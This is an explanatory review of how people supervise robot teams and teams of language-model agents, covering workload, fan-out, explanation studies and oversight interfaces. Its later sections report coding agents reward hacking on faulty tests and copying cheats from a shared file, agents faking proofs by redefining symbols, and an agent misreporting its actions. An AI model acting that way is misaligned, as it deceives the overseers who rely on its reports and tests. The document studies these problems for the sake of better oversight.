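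Grouping reduces the number much further. If 100 robots form ten groups of ten, there are 45 pairs of groups and 45 pairs of robots inside each group. An operator who tracks the groups and looks inside one at a time has 90 relations to consider instead of 4,950. This works only as long as the operator can treat a group's members as interchangeable. If a robot in one group is waiting for a particular robot in another, the operator can't see that dependency in the group view.

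The number of pairs is mainly useful for showing why a method of comparing agents that works for four may be unworkable for a hundred. It doesn't measure workload, because nobody tries to follow all 4,950 relations among a hundred agents, and one urgent dependency may take more thought than a hundred routine ones. It also leaves out constraints that involve three or more agents at once.

### Fan-out and its limits

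Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can manage. Its simple form uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working again:

Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works for 4 minutes by itself and then needs 1 minute of attention, the operator can help four other robots while it is working. The fan-out is therefore 4/1 + 1 = 5.

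This calculation treats the robots as independent. When they work together, the operator may have to check a robot's teammates before giving it a command. Suppose each check adds 15 seconds. In a team of four, an interaction then takes 1.75 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.3, so the operator can't manage all four. In a team of three, it takes 1.5 minutes and the fan-out is 3.7, so the operator can manage three robots instead of five. If a joint display cut each check to 5 seconds, the operator could manage four.

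A robot that needs help can also stop its partners. Suppose a task needs two robots at once, and each breaks down at random after an average of 4 minutes' work. The pair will work for an average of 2 minutes before one of them needs help. If every repair takes a minute and the operator always responds immediately, the pair works 67% of the time, compared with 80% for a robot that works alone. Four such robots on a task that needs them all would work 50% of the time. The simple formula leaves out this loss because it counts the other robots as still working.

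Coordination can also make the operator's job easier, because one command can direct a whole group. If 100 robots each needed a separate command every 15 minutes, the operator would have 9 seconds for each. If they worked in ten groups that each needed one command in that time, the operator would have 90 seconds per group. A single fan-out figure for a type of robot is therefore of little use for a team of them unless it comes with a description of how the robots depend on each other and whether the operator can command them together.

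### Ways to measure workload

| Measure | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Ask people to rate a task's demands, usually after they finish it | People may forget a short peak or average it away |
| Secondary task | Add a simple job, such as responding to tones, and see how much worse people do it when the main task gets harder | The extra job adds workload of its own |
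| Physiological estimate | Record signals such as heart rate and breathing, and convert them into a workload score | Stress, fatigue and movement affect the same signals |
| Response time | Time how long people take to answer or act | A slow answer may be a careful one, and a fast answer may be a guess |

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a workload questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. Their choices determine how much each scale counts towards the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

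The separate scales are worth reporting because the overall score could stay the same if a cluttered joint display reduced mental demand but increased frustration. People use the performance scale to rate how well they think they did, so ratings could improve simply because researchers told them their scores first.

### One commander with a hundred vehicles

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured workload during a US military research exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander used drones and ground robots to search a mock town and deal with simulated enemies. Through a virtual reality headset, the commander saw the vehicles on a three-dimensional model of the town.

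The software grouped vehicles that shared a tactic, such as surveying a building. The commander could give a group one command and let the software choose vehicles with the right equipment. A tree above the map showed which tactics had to finish before others could start, and pointing at a tactic highlighted the vehicles assigned to it. The commander could therefore see which vehicles were working together and some of the dependencies between tactics without comparing vehicles one by one.

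Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. It classed a score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) were overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, which is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.

The overload was concentrated in certain periods. On a day when important visitors were watching, the commander sent out as many vehicles as possible, and 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload. Later in that shift, one spell of overload lasted more than three and a half minutes while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. The longest spell, four and a quarter minutes, came the following day during repeated failures of the communication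 network.

Workload also rose when vehicles blocked each other and when the commander had to pick vehicles by hand. One commander described being "stuck in the mud" whenever the automatic selection was unreliable, with no attention left for anything else. In several of these situations, the commander had to go back to managing individual vehicles, so grouping no longer helped much.

The 3.1% figure is less certain than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. The visual part of the estimate therefore stayed the same however many vehicles the commander was trying to watch, so the algorithm may have missed some overload. It probably also flagged overload where there was none, because stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical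 workload. The noise meter failed during every shift at the site, and the researchers replaced the bad readings with random values around the average.

The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's estimates. About every ten minutes, they rated each type of workload from 1 to 7. Their average overall workload, converted to a 100-point scale, was 33, and the algorithm's average was about 47, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. On the visitors' day, the commander reported high stress but fairly low workload during a very busy period.

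Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system and been on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and sometimes told the commander which tactics to use. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, at least 12 of them simulated. The exercise shows that an expert with a support crew can command a fleet of this size for hours with only short periods of estimated overload. It's unclear how much of this was due to grouping, because nobody commanded the same fleet without it.

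Splitting the job between two people did not clearly reduce the work. In the last shift, both commanders worked at once, each covering part of the town. One said this lowered their workload, and the algorithm recorded no overload for that person. The other, whose workload the researchers didn't measure, found the shift harder because they also had to coordinate with their colleague, telling them about possible conflicts and working out whose command had caused what near the boundary.

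### Do explanations improve performance?

Several experiments have tested whether people work better with agents that explain themselves, but the participants were the agents' partners rather than their supervisors. A partner does part of the task and mainly needs to know what to do next, while a supervisor has to judge the whole team and decide whether to step in. Someone supervising nine agents has 36 pairs of agents to consider, whereas each member of a team of nine belongs to only eight pairs.

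In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues had 16 people each work with a software agent to find six coloured blocks and deliver them in order. The partners couldn't see each other, and only one could enter a room at a time. The agent always reported what it saw and did. In one condition it also stated its goal, such as going to a room to look for an orange block.

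Teams took about as long with explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593 seconds, p = 0.95). Participants felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when they got explanations, rating it 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.1 without. The experiment had so few people, and the times varied so much, that it could easily have missed a real difference of a minute.

Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. People may have lost as much time reading the explanations as they gained from them. Many assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they already had the right expectations. They could also usually guess the agent's goal from its actions. This last reason may be the most useful to a designer, because it suggests that explanations help most when they contain something people can't easily work out for themselves.

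*A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (Evertsz and Thangarajah, 2020) reports a study that comes closer to testing this. In the video game StarCraft, each participant worked with three software agents to form a screen around a messenger and protect it from attackers. Eight participants saw diagrams of the team's strategy and roles beforehand. During the game, they also saw the team's current plan with each member's task filled in. When enemies attacked from the east, for example, the plan showed the northern guard going to fight them and the participant moving north-west to fill the gap. Eight other participants had only written instructions.

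| What the participant had to do | Succeeded with diagrams | Succeeded without |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Stay out of the fight in the east | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Move north-west to fill the gap | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Return to formation | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Fight while keeping up with the team | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight the attacker from the south-east | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

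Some of these differences are unsurprising because the second group could not have known that the plan required them to move north-west. The study therefore compares having this information with not having it, rather than diagrams with text.

The eastern attack is more informative, because the second group's instructions made them responsible for the west side. Six of the eight left it anyway. They said afterwards that they remembered the instruction but thought the surprise attack had made it out of date. Evertsz and Thangarajah believe the live plan helped the first group by showing that the strategy still applied. A supervisor could make a similar mistake by stepping in when the team has already adapted to a problem.

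Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, explained joint strategies to participants before a game began. In their maze, one player has to stand on a button to hold a door open while the other fetches a jewel. The players can divide these jobs in several ways, and they lose time if they start with different plans. The researchers grouped similar games into strategies and identified the "landmarks" that every game in a group passed through. Some participants saw the landmarks as a series of pictures with captions written by ChatGPT, and others saw a video with the captions added at the landmarks. The rest saw a plain video or no explanation.

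The analysis covered 43 people. In their first maze game, those who had seen landmarks finished significantly faster than those who had seen no explanation, but those who had seen a plain video did not. In a simpler game, where the participant and two robots only had to avoid colliding, all three kinds of explanation led to faster times. Picking out the key moments of a plan plausibly matters more when the players depend on each other, although each group had only 7 to 14 people.

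The advantage disappeared by the end. After several practice games, participants played with a new partner that chose a strategy at random and didn't explain it. People who had seen explanations did not do significantly better in either game. The paper's abstract mentions more efficient collaboration with "new robot partners", which is true of the first game but not of this one. Pandya and colleagues think practice had taught everyone the task. Explanations may therefore be most valuable to people who can't practise first, which could include an operator facing an unfamiliar disaster.

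None of these three experiments measured workload. A partner who finished sooner may have had less to work out, or may have worked harder. Even if explanations make a partner's job easier, they may not help a supervisor, who has to take in explanations about the whole team without doing a part of the task that would help them judge which ones matter.

### What the studies measured

| Study | Person's role | What researchers recorded | Evidence about workload |
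|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Supervisor | Sensor-based estimates and ratings during the task | Measured, except for visual workload |
| Harbers and colleagues | Partner | Completion time and rated understanding | None |
| Evertsz and Thangarajah | Partner | Correct moves and ratings of the diagrams | None |
| Pandya and colleagues | Partner | Completion time, strategies followed and rated fluency | None |
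| Jang and Schunn | Reader of separate pages | Time, accuracy, memory and returns to earlier pages | Inferred from behaviour |
| Boggess and colleagues (2025), summary study | Reader of team summaries | Accuracy, response time and ratings | Inferred from accuracy |

Only one study in this table measured a supervisor's workload, and it had no second display for comparison. The summary study compared a joint account of a team with separate accounts, but its scores and response times don't show which took less effort.

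The evidence for the relation tool, which draws a robot formation as a single shape, consists of driving errors and completion times. Completion time would be a poor substitute for a workload measure in this case, because operators finished the pushing task fastest with only the cameras, the display that showed the least about coordination.

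## How do people follow teams of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses the next action, such as searching the web, running code or handing part of a job to another agent. Teams of these agents coordinate by sending messages, editing shared files and delegating subtasks. They have no physical formation for an operator to watch, and they can change their plan whenever a step fails. The methods for robots count how often a team moves between known states. Language-model agents often invent their subtasks as they go, so the same subtasks may never occur in a second run and be counted again.

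Teams of language-model agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, but these records can be hard to follow. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers about looking through these records for faults. The records often run to hundreds of exchanges, and all eight said the work took a lot of mental effort. One had to work out by hand whether the agents had done what they planned, because the logs didn't show it. Another warned against judging one agent's action by itself, since a later action could make up for a failure.

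Users have similar trouble. In *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians tried a system in which agents playing medical specialists debate a diagnosis. All eight found it hard to track what each agent had concluded and from which evidence, and seven had trouble spotting disagreements. One pointed out that a doctor who disagrees in a real meeting interrupts, whereas in the transcript the conflicting views just appeared in neighbouring paragraphs. Another said that by the time they noticed an agent misreading a test, it had already based several suggestions on the mistake.

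### A thousand agents and a shared database

By late 2026, some teams were far too large for anyone to read all their work as it happened. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports on 1,000 agents that the AI company Anthropic set to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and the agents had to write a proof that a computer could check. One agent led, the other 999 helped, and they finished in 28.7 hours.

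The agents ran on separate virtual machines and could communicate only through shared files and a database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. No researcher directed them. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

The team wrote roughly 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 100,000 hours to read them, or 50 years of full-time work. Anyone overseeing a team like this has to rely on summaries, samples or alerts.

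The agents can lose track of each other too. In Anthropic's early attempts at the proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. An operator could use the same graph to see what was holding up the proof. The 1,000 agents worked without Prove2Me, so an operator would have had to piece together their dependencies from database entries, notes and files.

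*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes another large team, which works in public on P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. About 20 hours after launch, the project had 117 agents at work and had run 5,369 agent sessions. Its *Live* page shows which agents each coordinating agent manages, who messaged whom, and the messages as written. This is useful, but messages don't reliably show which agents depend on each other's work, because an agent can ignore a message or build on a file that no message mentioned.

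A display can probably trace dependencies more easily when agents use each other like tools, with a defined request and a defined result, than when they work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. It can draw an arrow from each request to its result, but peers can influence each other through anything they both read. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents also work together more efficiently when they use each other like tools.

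### What the interfaces draw

Researchers have built several interfaces for following teams of language-model agents. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) starts from the user's goals, while AMBIPOM, presented in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), starts from the plan. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) introduces AGDebugger, a tool for developers. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. DiLLS comes from interviews with developers, and Kuai and colleagues describe an earlier system called AgentCoord.

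| Interface | What it displays | What the user can change | Does it draw dependencies between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrchVis | Goals, progress and conflicts | Goals, limits such as cost, and how to resolve a conflict | Yes, in a panel that opens on request or when goals conflict |
| AgentCoord | The team's coordination strategy | Roles, task dependencies and the flow of work | Yes, as part of the strategy |
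| AMBIPOM | A graph of subtasks, each with its agent | Any subtask, agent or link | Yes, as arrows showing which subtask uses another's output |
| DiLLS | Summaries at three levels, from the overall plan down to single operations | The level of detail | Partly: it groups related actions, and the user infers the rest |
| AGDebugger | The messages between agents | Messages, and the point from which a run restarts | No, the user infers them from the messages |
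| AgentGUI | Each agent's actions, timing, files and code | An agent's instructions, task or model | No, although helpers appear beside the agent that created them |

OrchVis illustrates what a drawn conflict can add. One agent books a flight to San Francisco and another books an evening show, and each booking looks fine alone. OrchVis highlights both goals if the flight lands too late for the show, and suggests repairs. It also gives each goal a score:

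S = (share of hard constraints met) + λ × (share of soft constraints met)

Hard constraints are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. If λ is 0.5, a trip that breaks one of four requirements but meets every preference scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A trip that meets every requirement and no preferences scores only 1. OrchVis separately reports whether the goal has been met, and a user should check that before the score. Zhou had not yet tested the system with users.

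AGDebugger does not draw dependencies between agents, but a developer can use it to test for them by returning to an earlier point, editing one agent's message and seeing whether another agent then acts differently. A single rerun proves little, because language models often respond differently to the same input. If the second agent departs from its original action in three of ten reruns with the original message and in nine of ten with the edited one, the message probably affects what that agent does.

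The graphs in AMBIPOM and AgentCoord show planned dependencies. If an agent also uses information from a source that the plan doesn't link to it, the graph can be as misleading as a list of separate tasks.

### What the first evaluations tested

Sheng and colleagues had 12 developers diagnose a faulty team, using both DiLLS and a cut-down version that showed only the individual operations. With the full version, the developers identified more potential errors and reported less mental demand and a lower workload. Most studies of robot teams lack such direct evidence about workload. But some of the extra errors identified may have been false alarms. The study also compared summaries with raw logs, so it doesn't show whether a joint account is better than a good summary of each agent.

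In a test of AMBIPOM, 13 people at an industry research lab repaired faulty plans for eight questions, four with the full system and four without its advanced editing tools. They made slightly better plans without these tools, although merging and splitting subtasks took less mental effort with them. Both versions drew the plan as a graph, so the study didn't test whether drawing dependencies helps.

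He and colleagues also noticed that, during a session, participants came to trust the automatic edits more and check the results less. As they tired, they began to accept plausible answers without looking at the intermediate steps. The study visits lasted from 70 minutes to nearly three hours, shorter than many operators' shifts.

A separate test with no human participants shows why dependencies matter when somebody edits a plan. A language model repaired broken plans for maths problems. The repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% of the time when it saw and rewrote just the faulty part. The gap was widest for repairs that merged parallel subtasks (76% against 2%) and almost as wide for those that required a new subtask (86% against 12.8%). A sensible local correction can evidently stop the parts of a plan from working together.

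Zhao and colleagues report that users understood agents' activity 38% faster with AgentGUI than with an existing dashboard, based on a drop in the average time per question from 145 seconds to 90. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about one recorded run in each interface. The questions covered details such as how long the agent had spent on something or which files it had produced, and the quiz included directions on where to look. Participants also answered more questions correctly with AgentGUI (93% against 80%) and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

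AgentGUI makes it quicker to look things up. But each run came from a single agent, and the questions didn't test whether people could see how agents affected each other. Zhao and colleagues call for experiments in which people steer agents, preferably several, while they run.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

An operator who finds information faster may still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, which shows a step-by-step trace of what an agent does as it browses the web and runs code. Each trace covered one agent rather than a team, but most records of teams consist of traces like these.

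In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in whenever they liked. Working together, the participants and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of 12 when comparing aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

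The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether the answer was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants caught | Average time on wrong answers |
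|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 542 s |

The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A diagram of a team's work could mislead people in the same way, because it may show the right agents doing the right subtasks in the right order even when one of them has passed on a wrong number.

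For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the matching text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

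| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. They didn't catch more errors. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that they no longer rejected.

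The change in confidence could be the bigger problem. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful signal to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. This result rests on 11 missed errors per interface, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero. If the result holds, it would be a serious drawback for operators who decide what to recheck by how sure they feel.

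The interface may have caused this by displaying the agent's mistakes as facts. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand but based them on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have raised confidence. They also note that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have made accuracy more similar between the two interfaces. People would probably do this less in everyday use.

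### Cheating that spreads through a shared file

A team's log poses a further problem because one agent's work may cause another agent's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrates this in 17 experiments with coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

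In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of code that their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". The share of agents that cheated was 7% among those working alone, 94% among those in teams if the file contained an accepted cheat, and 4% if it contained only honest work.

An operator reading one agent's log would see it open a file, write some code and pass the tests. Searching for copied code might not help, because every cheating agent in the experiment that checked this had written original code. A chart of who did which task, or a partial order built from shared tasks, would not show the connection either, because the agents worked in private copies and completed no task together. A display could show it by drawing an arrow from each entry in the file to every agent that opened it.

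Such an arrow would show only that influence was possible. Agents may also cheat because they received the same instruction. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that instruction, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated. Establishing influence required experiments that changed only the file's contents.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the file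 was empty.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. After a rejection, the more urgent question for an operator is which agents have already seen the entry, though someone who reads "rejected" in a log might reasonably consider the matter closed.

These rates apply to particular models and one kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. The researcher also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

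Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents proving mathematical statements. One agent discovered that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. Before long the team had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

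Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell how much of this is influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where agents picked up exploits from a message board, but the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Can agents explain their own teamwork?

Operators can ask language-model agents why they acted as they did and will usually get a fluent answer, but even the agents' simple statements about what happened can be wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent's log listed three items added to an order, and the participant believed it, although the shopping cart contained two.

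Explanations of why an agent did something are harder to check. In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied a cheat often wrote that the team's record showed the approach was acceptable. If that were the only reason, removing the sign of acceptance should have stopped the copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, removing the "accepted" labels reduced the number of agents that copied only from 81 to 74 of 84, but the agents could still read the sentence explaining how acceptance worked. Acceptance was therefore one cause of the copying, but most agents copied the cheat even after the system had withdrawn its approval.

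The rest of the explanation may be that the file showed agents a method that worked, which few of them might mention as a reason. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the actual causes of its behaviour, and treats the label experiments as stronger evidence than what the agents wrote.

Both studies show that an agent's account can be wrong about its actions and incomplete about its reasons. Neither study asked agents to describe how they had worked together and then checked the answers against a record of what each agent had read and used, but there is little reason to expect agents to describe a teammate's influence any better. The same caution applies to DiLLS, which builds its summaries by questioning the agents' system in ordinary language, though it also lets developers open the underlying logs.

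A display can check some parts of an agent's account automatically. If an agent reports that it used a teammate's latest figures, the system can look up which version of the file the agent opened and when, but not whether the figures changed the agent's decision. To find that out, somebody has to rerun the step without them.
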